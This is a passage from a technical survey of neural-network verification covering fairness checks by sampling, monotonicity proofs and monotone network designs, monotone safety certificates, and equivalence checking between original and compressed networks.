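VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the network on them and counts the approvals. Sampling works for parity because an approval rate is an average, so rare exceptions hardly change it. It would not work for individual fairness, because a single unfairly treated pair is a violation and sampling could miss it.

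The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Standard formulas limit the error after a fixed number of samples, but nobody knows beforehand how many samples the answer will need. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first convincing result makes mistakes more likely, because every check is another chance for a misleading result. VeriFair therefore uses a limit that holds whenever the sampling stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a rate after n samples is at most

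√((0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ)) / n).

In the example, the ratio of 0.5 is so far below 0.8 that it would stay below 0.8 even if both estimated rates were off by 0.083. About 2,500 samples per group are typically enough to estimate the rates that accurately, with a total failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the first group's approval rate were 0.395, the ratio would be 0.79 and VeriFair would need about 2.3 million samples per group. If the ratio were exactly 0.8, no number of samples would reliably settle whether it is below 0.8.

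VeriFair solved each of the 39 problems in FairSquare's full benchmark, which also includes decision trees, within 200 seconds. FairSquare timed out on four but was faster than VeriFair on nine.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a classifier that recognises drawings of dogs. A second network generated the drawings and served as the population model. Together the two networks have 16 million parameters. They checked whether the classifier recognises dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair used 28,000 drawings and took about ten minutes to find that it does not. The true ratio is about 0.59. When they set the threshold to 0.59, VeriFair had not returned an answer after 96 hours.

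### Learned Markov chains

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also uses samples, but builds a Markov chain from them, which is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The simplest chain goes from a starting state to the applicant's group and then to the decision. Sampling continues until each state has enough observations for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. In the paper's tests, the guarantee was an error of at most one percentage point in the difference between two rates, with 90% confidence.

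For an income network with six layers, 2,850 samples took one second. The network put 84.8% of women and 88.0% of men in class 1, a gap of 3.2 points, which is within the ten-point limit. But these samples came from a uniform distribution over all input values. If class 1 means an income above $50,000, as the task suggests, only about 24% of the people in the data belong to it. The result is therefore little evidence of how the network treats real applicants.

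The choice of groups can also change the result. A credit network failed the fairness check because the rates of two age groups differed by 16.8 points. It passed when Sun and colleagues merged the ages into two groups to compare their method with VeriFair.

The simplest chain contains the same information as a count of decisions in each group. Sun and colleagues add states for other inputs or hidden neurons to find the source of a difference. However, these states can hide unfairness, because a chain's next step depends only on its current state. In the example, suppose the chain passes through a state for "x1 above 0.5" or "x1 below 0.5" before the decision. Half of each group reaches the upper state. From there, everyone with x2 = 1 and half of those with x2 = 0 get a "yes". If the groups are equally large, the approval probability from the upper state is 0.75. Both groups then have an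 approval rate of 0.375 in the chain, a ratio of 1, although the true ratio is 0.5. More samples would not correct this. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their main fairness results by using only group and decision states.

### Hard bounds and statistical guarantees

VeriFair can give a wrong answer because of an unlucky sample, but the user sets the probability of this. Making that probability very small takes little extra computation. In the drawing test, reducing it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ increased the running time from five minutes to ten. At 10⁻¹⁰, a wrong answer is far more likely to come from a mistake in the code or in the population model.

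PV's bounds do not depend on chance, but PV ignores rounding errors when it computes probabilities. Boetius and colleagues say they could extend PV to account for these errors.

The two approaches also slow down for different reasons. PV's running time grows with the number of inputs, and an hour was not enough for it to handle eight census variables. VeriFair's running time depends on how long one run of the network takes, how close the ratio is to the threshold and how rare the groups are. Rarity matters because VeriFair samples applicants from the whole population and discards those outside the group it is measuring. It kept about one in five in FairSquare's benchmark, but would keep one in a thousand for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

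With few inputs, neither approach is always better. Boetius and colleagues compared PV's bounding procedure with ε-ProVe, a sampling tool that gives 99.9% confidence, on 36 ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each. Both tools computed an upper bound on how often each network violates the rule φ2. Within a minute, PV's procedure found a tighter bound than ε-ProVe on 16 networks, while ε-ProVe's bound was tighter on the other 20.

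### When the population model is wrong

All these results depend on the population model, and a mistake in it can reverse them. FairSquare's benchmark assigns some probability to impossible people, such as people with negative ages. Under these distributions, PV proved parity for all three networks, and VeriFair reached the same verdicts. PV's proofs were correct for the distributions it was given, but when Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, the network with three inputs failed parity under two of the three distributions.

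Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to data. Boetius and colleagues did this for their benchmark, but they advise against using the network's own training data in practice, because errors in those data would also affect the proof. They want experts in the field to build the model, and they suggest that an auditor could choose an unfavourable one.

VeriFair can also work without a model by sampling real applicants as they arrive. An unfair network might then make decisions for some time before VeriFair detects the problem. The guarantee also assumes the applicants are independent draws from a population that doesn't change.

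If the population changes, the verifier can reuse part of a proof based on boxes. Whether everyone in a box gets a "yes" depends only on the network, so only the probabilities of the boxes have to be recomputed. After three rounds in the example, the boxes for x2 = 0 are "no" below 0.625, undecided up to 0.75 and "yes" above that. If x1 becomes uniform on [0.5, 1] in this group, the same boxes put its approval rate between 0.5 and 0.75. The other group's rate is still between 0.5 and 0.625, so the ratio is at least 0.8. This proves parity for the new population, although the same boxes refuted it for the old one. PV normally stores only the running totals, so it would have to keep the boxes to reuse them.

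A proof can also allow for errors in the population model from the start. Suppose the model may misplace up to a share η of each group's probability. Each approval rate can then be wrong by at most η. If ℓ is the lower bound for the disadvantaged group and u the upper bound for the advantaged one, parity holds for every such population when

(ℓ − η)/(u + η) ≥ 0.8.

For rates of 0.45 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the threshold, but the condition holds only for η up to about 0.028. Misplacing 3% of each group could therefore break parity.

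The most cautious approach is to require parity for every population in which the two groups have the same distribution of other inputs. In some of these populations, all applicants are identical except for their group. If they would get a "yes" in the advantaged group and a "no" in the disadvantaged one, the ratio is zero. The requirement therefore amounts to a one-sided form of individual fairness, in which belonging to the disadvantaged group never turns a "yes" into a "no". Proving this requires no population model, but the proof does not cover groups whose other inputs are distributed differently, as in the example with x1 uniform on [0, 0.8] in one group.

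## Monotonicity: checking it and building it in

A network is monotone in one or more inputs if raising any or all of them, while holding the rest fixed, never lowers the output. For example, a lender may require that a higher income never lowers a credit score. The rule that belonging to a disadvantaged group never turns a "yes" into a "no" is also a monotonicity requirement.

If the output should fall as an input rises, the same definition applies to the negated input. For their loan data, Liu, Han and colleagues require in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that the predicted risk of default never fall as the debt-to-income ratio rises, and never rise with income or length of employment. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues warn that someone could wrongly impose monotonicity on an input.

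Checking monotonicity one input at a time is enough, but only if each check covers all values of the other inputs. For h(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), raising either input from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so both checks at (0, 0) pass. Raising both inputs to 1 lowers the output to −1. Liu and colleagues found a real example in the Compas data. Around one person's record, their network looked monotone in each of four inputs, but changing several of them together violated monotonicity.

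### The sign of the derivative

Monotonicity is a property of two runs, but a verifier can prove it with a single copy of the network. If the derivative with respect to xᵢ is nonnegative throughout a box, the output cannot fall as xᵢ increases within that box. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to bound derivatives with the chain rule and interval arithmetic.

In the example network, let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. The weights of x2 are 1 and −1, so the derivative in x2 is s1 − s2. The bounds on the slopes only place this derivative in [−1, 1], which doesn't determine its sign. But on the unit square the first neuron's input, x1 + x2, is never negative, so the neuron is always on and s1 = 1. The derivative is then 1 − s2, which lies in [0, 1], so the output is non-decreasing in x2.

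The proof holds only for the square. Outside it, raising x2 can lower the output, since f(0, −1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0. The derivative in x1 is s1 + s2, which is never negative, so the network is monotone in x1 everywhere.

In deeper networks, interval arithmetic ignores how slopes in different layers are related, as it does for ordinary bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead carries linear bounds through the product of the layers' derivatives. Such bounds also give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses them to check an income-prediction network for monotonicity around 100 test examples, and reports little monotonicity in capital gains or losses.

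### Training until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues compute the smallest derivative exactly for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the limits of its input. For input k, they solve the MILP

minimise Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ·zᵢ, subject to lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ) ≤ wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ.

The network is monotone if the minimum is at least 0 for every required input. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound reaches 0. The program needs one 0-or-1 variable per neuron, half as many as a product network needs.

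For x2 in the example, the verifier minimises z1 − z2. When a neuron's input is exactly 0, the constraints allow zᵢ to be either 0 or 1, and both neurons have input 0 at (0, 0). The solver can therefore set z1 = 0 and z2 = 1 and return −1, a false alarm. Bounds on the first neuron show that its input is never negative, so the verifier can fix z1 = 1 beforehand. The minimum is then 0, which completes the proof.

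With 100 hidden neurons, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Solving the problem exactly becomes impractical at around 1,000 integer variables, so for deeper networks Liu and colleagues divide the layers into two-layer blocks and verify each block separately. A chain of monotone blocks is monotone, but a monotone network can also contain blocks that fail the check. For example, two blocks that each compute −x combine to give x. Single-layer blocks would be even easier to verify, but the check would then reduce to checking the signs of the weights.

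An ordinary network rarely passes, so training and verification alternate:

1. Train the network with a penalty on negative derivatives, measured at 1,024 random points in each training step.
2. Solve the MILP for each block.
3. If any block fails, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and return to step 1.

The random points can miss violations, but the final proof covers the whole input region. Nothing guarantees that the loop ends with an accurate network.

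In four of the resulting networks, 28% to 43% of the paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights would not have proved monotonicity. Accuracy was slightly higher than that of deep lattice networks, an established monotone design, at 68.8% against 67.9% on the Compas data and 65.2% against 65.1% on the loan data.

### Correcting each prediction

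Sivaraman and colleagues correct a trained network's answers without changing the network. For an input x, an SMT solver finds the network's largest output over all inputs that are lower than or equal to x in the monotone features and equal to x in the rest. That value replaces the network's answer. The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone, because raising a monotone feature of x only adds candidates, so the maximum can't fall. The lower envelope uses the smallest output over inputs that are higher than or equal to x in the monotone features and equal to x in the rest.

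With x1 = 0 and x2 between −1 and 1, the example network computes |x2|. Its upper envelope is 1 everywhere, because the network already outputs 1 at x2 = −1. Its lower envelope is 0 when x2 is negative and x2 otherwise. Both envelopes are monotone, but their outputs are very different, so Sivaraman and colleagues choose the one that fits the training data better.

Fixing x makes the search much smaller. On a network that predicts cars' fuel economy, correcting a prediction took a few seconds, while finding the worst pair of inputs for a single feature took 48 minutes. Up to half of the cars in the data had a counterexample, so the correction was needed. However, the solver has to run for every prediction, and its running time grows with the size of the network.

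The counterexamples can also improve training. For each training example, the COMET tool finds the worst violations above and below it and adds them to the data. In regression tasks, it labels the example and its counterexamples with the average of their predictions. On average, this training removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data. Because some remain, the envelope is still needed for a guarantee.

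On Boston house prices, with predictions required to fall as crime rises, the original network had a mean squared error of 14.37. The envelope alone reduced it to 14.02, retraining alone to 11.66, and both together to 11.07. Enforcing monotonicity can therefore improve accuracy when it matches the data, although results varied by two to three points between data splits.

### What non-negative weights rule out

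A network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, because every layer then preserves the order of its inputs. Networks built this way don't need individual proofs of monotonicity. The condition isn't necessary, since the example network is monotone on the square despite a weight of −1.

With ReLU, the condition excludes many monotone functions. ReLU is convex, and adding or composing increasing convex functions gives another convex function, so the network is convex too. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) uses √x on [0, 1] as an example. Suppose a convex function is within c of √x everywhere on this interval. It is at most c at 0 and 1 + c at 1, so convexity makes it at most 1/4 + c at x = 1/4. It must also be at least 1/2 − c there, because √(1/4) = 1/2, so c is at least 1/8, however large the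 network is.

Even some convex functions, such as max(x1 + x2, 2·x1), can't be represented by ReLU networks with non-negative weights. In these networks, raising x2 can only switch more neurons on, so it can't reduce the effect of x1. But for this function, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output when x2 = 0 and only 1 when x2 = 1. Any such network must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 at one or more corners of the unit square.

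Unlike the example network, a ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotone in floating-point arithmetic, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger. This assumes that the computer always adds the terms in the same order.

### Activations that restore the missing functions

Mikulincer and Reichman proved that a four-layer network of threshold neurons with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function on [0, 1]ᵈ. A threshold neuron outputs 1 when its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The best earlier construction needed d + 1 layers for d inputs.

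Two layers are not enough, for example, to output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any neuron that is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which of its weights is larger. The output's increases from (0, 0) to those two points therefore add up to at least 1, but both should be 0.

The four-layer network can be very large. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and a permitted error of ε, the construction uses (d + 2)·(L·√d/ε)ᵈ neurons. Approximating the example function within 0.1 takes 3,200 neurons with this construction, while two ReLUs and one negative weight compute it exactly. Mikulincer and Reichman also proved that some monotone functions require exponentially many threshold neurons if all weights are non-negative, but only polynomially many if negative weights are allowed.

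Thresholds are also unsuitable for gradient-based training because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, divide the neurons of each layer among three activation functions. For ReLU, these are:

- max(0, z), which is convex
- min(0, z), which is concave
- z clipped to between −1 and 1, which is bounded on both sides.

They proved that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with no more layers than inputs. The proof uses only the clipped activation function, but networks that mostly use the other two are easier to train.

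Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) showed in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that the clipped function is unnecessary. Four layers suffice if the activation alternates between max(0, z) and min(0, z) from layer to layer. Since min(0, z) = −ReLU(−z), negating the weights before and after a ReLU has the same effect as replacing it with min(0, z). For instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) = min(x, 1) is increasing and concave. A ReLU network with an even number of layers and only non-positive weights is therefore monotone. With at least four layers, it can also approximate every monotone function, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot do.

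The final design accepts weights of either sign. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(x), and a negative one multiplies ReLU(−x). Since ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, its product with a negative weight rises. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network without constraining the weights.

### Other designs and how they compare

Min-max networks, which Sill introduced in 1997, divide linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, take the maximum within each group, and then take the minimum over all groups. The example function is a min-max network with one group, which contains x1 + x2 and 2·x1. Min-max networks can approximate every monotone function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana describe them as very difficult to train.

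Lattice networks store output values on a grid and interpolate between them. The function is monotone if the stored values never decrease as an input increases, a condition that can be written as a set of linear constraints. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have deployed lattice methods in ranking systems. A full grid over d inputs, with two grid points per input, has 2ᵈ entries, so larger models combine many small grids.

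A Lipschitz bound can also enforce monotonicity. If every partial derivative of a network g lies between −K and K, then g(x) + K·(x1 + … + x_d) is monotone in all inputs. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this idea with a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant. The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted this architecture to classify particle decays in real time.

The table combines results reported by Sartor and colleagues with COMET's own results. Higher is better for accuracy and lower for error.

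| Method | Compas accuracy (%) | Loan accuracy (%) | Fuel economy, squared error | Heart disease accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and certifying (Liu) | 68.8 | 65.2 | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | 8.81 | 86 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 13.34 | 86 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 10.14 | 75 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 10.31 | 89 |
| Three activations (Runje) | 69.2 | 65.3 | 8.37 | 89 |
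| Lipschitz-limited network | 69.3 | 65.4 | 7.58 | 90 |
| Weights of either sign (Sartor) | 69.5 | 65.4 | 7.34 | 94 |

The newer built-in designs match or beat the methods that need a solver, but the differences on the first two data sets are small. The Compas test set has 1,235 people, so the full 1.7-point range corresponds to 21 people. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the best five of ten runs. Their design has a clearer advantage in size, with 177 parameters in their loan network compared with 8,502 in the certified one.

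*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a network that learns a separate increasing curve for every connection. A person can plot and inspect these curves. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of other monotone networks.

### Extreme outputs at two corners

Once a network is known to be monotone in all its inputs, many other proofs need very little computation. On any box, the lowest output is at the corner where every input is lowest, and the highest is at the opposite corner. For the example on the unit square, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 2, so two runs give the exact range.

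Checking local robustness can take only one run of a monotonic network. For the box around (0.8, 0.2) in the first section, a "yes" at the lowest corner, (0.7, 0.1), proves a "yes" everywhere in the box. For global robustness, the largest increase in the output comes from raising all inputs together, so the verifier doesn't have to search for the second input.

If the network is monotone in only some inputs, the verifier can set those inputs to their extreme values and search over the rest. The verifier in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) checks each box for monotonicity, which reduced the number of splits it needed.

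### Safety certificates for monotone systems

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses corner checks to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. The method requires the system itself to be monotone, meaning that a higher state or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state. In a traffic model, for example, more cars now never mean fewer cars later. The method also requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe, as when a road counts as congested at any density above a threshold.

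The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is low on the starting states, high on the unsafe ones and unable to cross a limit in between as the system runs. Alavi and colleagues proved that a safe system of this kind always has a monotone barrier certificate. They train a monotone network to be B and divide the states into boxes. For limits γ ≤ δ < η, three conditions are sufficient:

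- B is at most γ at the highest corner of every box of starting states.
- B is at least η at the lowest corner of every box of unsafe states.
- For every box, if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, then B is at most δ at the state that follows the highest corner under the largest disturbance.

The third condition covers a whole box because any state in the box with B ≤ δ lies above the lowest corner, and its next state can't be higher than the highest corner's next state.

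Suppose a tank loses half its water every hour and then takes in up to 0.2 of its capacity. It starts at most 0.3 full and must never reach 0.8. Let B be the water level, with γ = 0.3, δ = 0.45 and η = 0.8, and split the levels into two boxes at 0.5. From 0.5, the next level is at most 0.45, so the lower box passes. The upper box has no state with B ≤ 0.45, so it needs no check. This proves that the tank is always safe, using only one step of the simulator.

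Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 13 minutes with 13,666 simulator queries, and a traffic network with 1,000 states in nine minutes with 151,001 queries. Of two existing methods, one didn't converge on either network within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory on both. The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of states if the number of boxes stays fixed, but one version of a two-state traffic problem needed 103,000 boxes. Checking several steps ahead can reduce the number of boxes, and for the 1,000-state traffic network Alavi and colleagues checked 50,000 steps ahead.

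The max-monotone network of Alavi and colleagues extends min-max networks. It passes each group's maximum through a small one-input network with non-negative weights before taking the minimum, and adds a group that contains the largest input itself. Searches using min-max networks and ordinary networks with non-negative weights, each of similar size, found no certificate within 12 hours on the traffic problem or on a population model with 2,000 states. Alavi and colleagues note that this could be because these networks are hard to train rather than because they lack expressive power.

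The method treats the system as a black box and assumes it is monotone, usually based on knowledge of its physics. If that assumption is wrong, the corner checks can pass even though the system is unsafe. Systems whose parts inhibit each other, such as predators and prey, are often not monotone. Researchers can embed them in monotone systems with more states.

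## Equivalence between a network and its compressed or updated version

Developers often change a network after they have tested or verified it. Pruning removes neurons or connections, quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, and retraining adjusts the weights to new data. The changed network computes a different function, so proofs about the original no longer apply. An equivalence proof can extend their guarantees to the new network. For example, if the original's output never exceeds 2 and the new network's output always stays within 0.1 of it, the new output never exceeds 2.1. Equivalence is also easy to state, because the original network serves as the specification.

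### Three definitions

Let f be the original network, g the new one and D the input region. The literature uses three main definitions:

- **Equivalence within ε:** for all x in D, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for all x in D, class f(x) = class g(x).
- **Confidence-based equivalence:** for all x in D with conf f(x) ≥ t, class f(x) = class g(x).

Equivalence within ε suits networks that output a quantity, and the other two suit classifiers. Equivalence within ε doesn't imply top-1 equivalence, because a tiny change in the scores can change the predicted class near a decision boundary. The reverse fails too, since multiplying all scores by 10 keeps every predicted class but can change the scores by more than ε.

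Teuber and colleagues introduced the confidence-based definition in 2024. They argue that top-1 equivalence is usually impossible to prove over a large region because pruning always changes some decisions. Their definition uses only the original network's confidence because people already trust that network.

### Rounding one weight

Suppose a compression tool rounds the weight −1 in the example network to −0.9:

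g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2).

The first neuron has the same weights in both networks, so it contributes nothing to the difference in output. The inputs to the second neuron differ by (x1 − 0.9·x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0.1·x2, which lies between 0 and 0.1 on the unit square. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so rounding raises the output by at most 0.1. The output rises by exactly 0.1 at (1, 1), where f(1, 1) = 2 and g(1, 1) = 2.1.

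| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Intervals for each network separately | 3 |
| Exact range of each network separately | 2.1 |
| Linear bounds on the product network | 0.53 |
| Difference bound | 0.1 |

If an output of 1 or more means "yes", the two networks are not top-1 equivalent. At (0.49, 0.4), the original gives 0.98, a "no", and the rounded network gives 1.02, a "yes". The class changes only when the original's output is near 1. If "no" always has a score of 1, the difference bound proves that the class stays the same whenever the original's confidence is at least 0.525. The exact confidence threshold is about 0.512.

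### MILP and geometric path enumeration

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding equivalence within ε is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes finding a counterexample NP-complete. The proof turns verification of a single network into an equivalence problem. It compares the network with a copy whose extra neurons encode the property, so the outputs differ by more than ε only if the property is violated. Comparing two networks is therefore as hard in the worst case as verifying one, even if the two are nearly identical. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues proved the same result for top-1 equivalence and showed that the confidence-based version is at least as hard.

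MILPEquiv, by Kleine Büning and colleagues, encodes both networks and the equivalence property in a single mixed-integer linear program. The networks can have different numbers of layers and neurons. MILPEquiv can also compute the largest radius around an input within which the property holds. It worked well on small problems, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 inputs and 84 ReLUs in total.

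Geometric path enumeration instead cuts the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear. Tran and colleagues developed it for single networks, and Teuber and colleagues extended it to pairs in a tool called NNEquiv. The exact version works as follows:

1. Pass the whole input region through the first network, and cut it in two at every ReLU whose input changes sign.
2. Take each resulting piece of the input region, pass it through the second network and cut it again where necessary.
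3. On each final piece, subtract the two linear outputs and find the largest difference with a linear program.

In the example, the original network cuts the square along x1 = x2. The rounded network then cuts only the upper piece, along x1 = 0.9·x2. This leaves three pieces:

| Piece | g − f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | 0.1·x2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9·x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | x1 − 0.9·x2 | 0.1 |
| x1 ≤ 0.9·x2 | 0 | 0 |

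The middle piece is a thin wedge that narrows as the two networks' weights get closer. Such thin pieces cause numerical errors. In one case, a solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore uses exact arithmetic to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

The exact version took 54,390 seconds in total on nine pairs of networks. Approximating some ReLUs with zonotopes, and splitting only when the approximation was too loose, reduced this to 1,553 seconds. With perfect advance knowledge of when to stop splitting, it would have taken 635 seconds.

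The table compares this faster version with MILPEquiv on five of the nine pairs. The smaller copies are networks trained to imitate the original, and the digit images have 8 × 8 pixels.

| Networks compared | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original and retrained | within 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu, original and smaller copy | within 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 hours |
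| Another ACAS Xu network and smaller copy | within 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, smallest pair | top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, largest pair | top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

NNEquiv was better on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs. NNEquiv also refuted equivalence more often, finding counterexamples for 890 of 900 pairs within two minutes each, while MILPEquiv found at most 315.

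### ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff

ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff, both by Paulsen and colleagues, apply difference bounds to two networks with the same structure. Each layer adds only a small difference when its weights hardly change, as in a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Retraining changes a network's weights more than shortening them does. In the 2021 tests by Teuber and colleagues, ReluDiff quickly verified aircraft networks with shortened weights, which differed from the original weights by about 0.00009 on average. In retrained networks, the average change was about 0.48, roughly 5,000 times as large. On these networks, ReluDiff was slower than NNEquiv and could not prove equivalence within 0.05.

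VeryDiff, the 2024 tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses differential zonotopes. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference zonotope starts at zero and grows only where the weights differ. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

The tests used pruned networks, some of which were trained further after pruning. The table shows how many problems each tool solved for equivalence within ε.

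| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

On the aircraft problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so its comparison with VeryDiff was separate. In that comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 aircraft problems and 457 digit problems, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410. On the digit networks, VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN, which searches for them with dedicated attacks. VeryDiff is also incomplete because it splits only inputs.

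### Where tracking the difference helps

On the pruned digit networks, VeryDiff proved equivalence within ε for about 15 times as many problems with difference zonotopes as without them. For top-1 equivalence, difference zonotopes only slowed VeryDiff down.

The lead is the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score. If a difference bound shows that compression can reduce this lead by at most r, the bound still doesn't rule out a different winning class. Top-1 equivalence assumes only that the lead in the original network is at least 0, so the lead in the compressed network could be as low as −r. Teuber and colleagues conclude that no difference-tracking method can help here, whatever shapes it uses for its bounds.

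A confidence threshold of t requires the original's lead to be at least ln(t/(1 − t)), so the compressed network's lead is at least

ln(t/(1 − t)) − r.

If this is positive, the class can't change. For t = 0.9, compression can reduce the lead by up to 2.2.

The result for top-1 equivalence has exceptions. In the example, rounding only raises the output, so the difference bound proves that every "yes" remains a "yes", even at the threshold, but it can't prove that every "no" remains a "no".

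They also tested confidence-based equivalence on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must run within strict time limits, which makes pruning attractive. The input regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the data, not small neighbourhoods of known examples. VeryDiff proved equivalence on 77 problems and α,β-CROWN on 18. On the problems that both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

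That median covers at most 18 problems, so the number of proofs is more informative. α,β-CROWN could prove a guarantee for only ten of the pruned networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff proved a lower, and therefore more useful, confidence threshold. For the other three, both tools needed a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a lead of about 16 and may exclude most inputs.

### Replacing the activation functions

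*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) uses difference tracking when the activation functions change and the weights stay the same. A common encryption scheme lets a server run a network on data it can't read, but supports little more than addition and multiplication. Developers therefore replace each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it accurately only over a limited range.

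For the second neuron in the example, whose input z lies between −1 and 1, a suitable polynomial is z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16. It differs from ReLU(z) by at most 1/16 on that range, so the network's output also changes by at most 1/16. But at z = 10, it gives about 55 instead of 10. In a deep network, one such error can make later values grow until the decrypted answer is useless.

Developers usually estimate the ranges from sample data. On one image classifier built this way, Kern and colleagues found small rotations and noise that pushed 46.7% of test images outside the estimated ranges. Their method instead uses a verifier to prove a range for every neuron, then bounds the difference between the polynomial network and the original. None of the inputs they tried left the proven ranges, but the classifier was 75.1% accurate, compared with 77.3% for the version that used estimated ranges.

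### Searching for the fewest bits

An equivalence checker can also help choose how far to compress a network. Quantization replaces each weight with a whole number multiplied by a fixed step. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, four bits give a step of 2/15, or about 0.13, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.53. Each extra bit roughly halves the step.

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, search for the smallest total number of bits, with a separate choice for each layer. Their tool alternates between two steps:

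1. A genetic algorithm looks for the fewest bits that preserve the class on a list of known inputs.
2. A software verifier checks whether the original and quantized networks agree throughout the chosen input regions. If it finds a counterexample, it adds it to the list, and the search starts again.

Five aircraft networks needed 5 to 14 bits per layer, while small classifiers of flowers, seeds and digits needed 2 to 4. For the digit networks, verification worked only when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary, and it timed out when all of them could.

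Every successful run passed verification on the first attempt, so these tests never needed the counterexample loop. The verified regions were also small, with one region around a single sample from each class. One flower classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% despite the proof, because the other flowers lay outside those regions. The verified code rounds only the weights and computes in double precision, so the proofs don't cover a device that does all its calculations with small whole numbers.

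### Reusing an old proof

If only one rule matters, the developer can recheck that rule on the new network instead of proving equivalence. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) speeds up the recheck by reusing the proof for the original network.

A proof by case splitting shows that no counterexample exists for any combination of neuron signs. Often only a few of the signs are needed to rule out a counterexample. Li and Li remove unneeded signs until every remaining one is necessary, which leaves a minimal unsatisfiable core. For the compressed network, the verifier first checks whether each old core still rules out a counterexample, and searches again only where one fails.

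The proof that the example network's output never exceeds 2.05 has two cores, "second neuron on" and "second neuron off", because the first neuron is always on. After rounding, the "off" case still gives x1 + x2, which is at most 2. The "on" case gives 2·x1 + 0.1·x2, which can reach 2.1, so that core fails and a new search finds the counterexample (1, 1). If the limit were 2.2, both cores would still hold and no new search would be needed.

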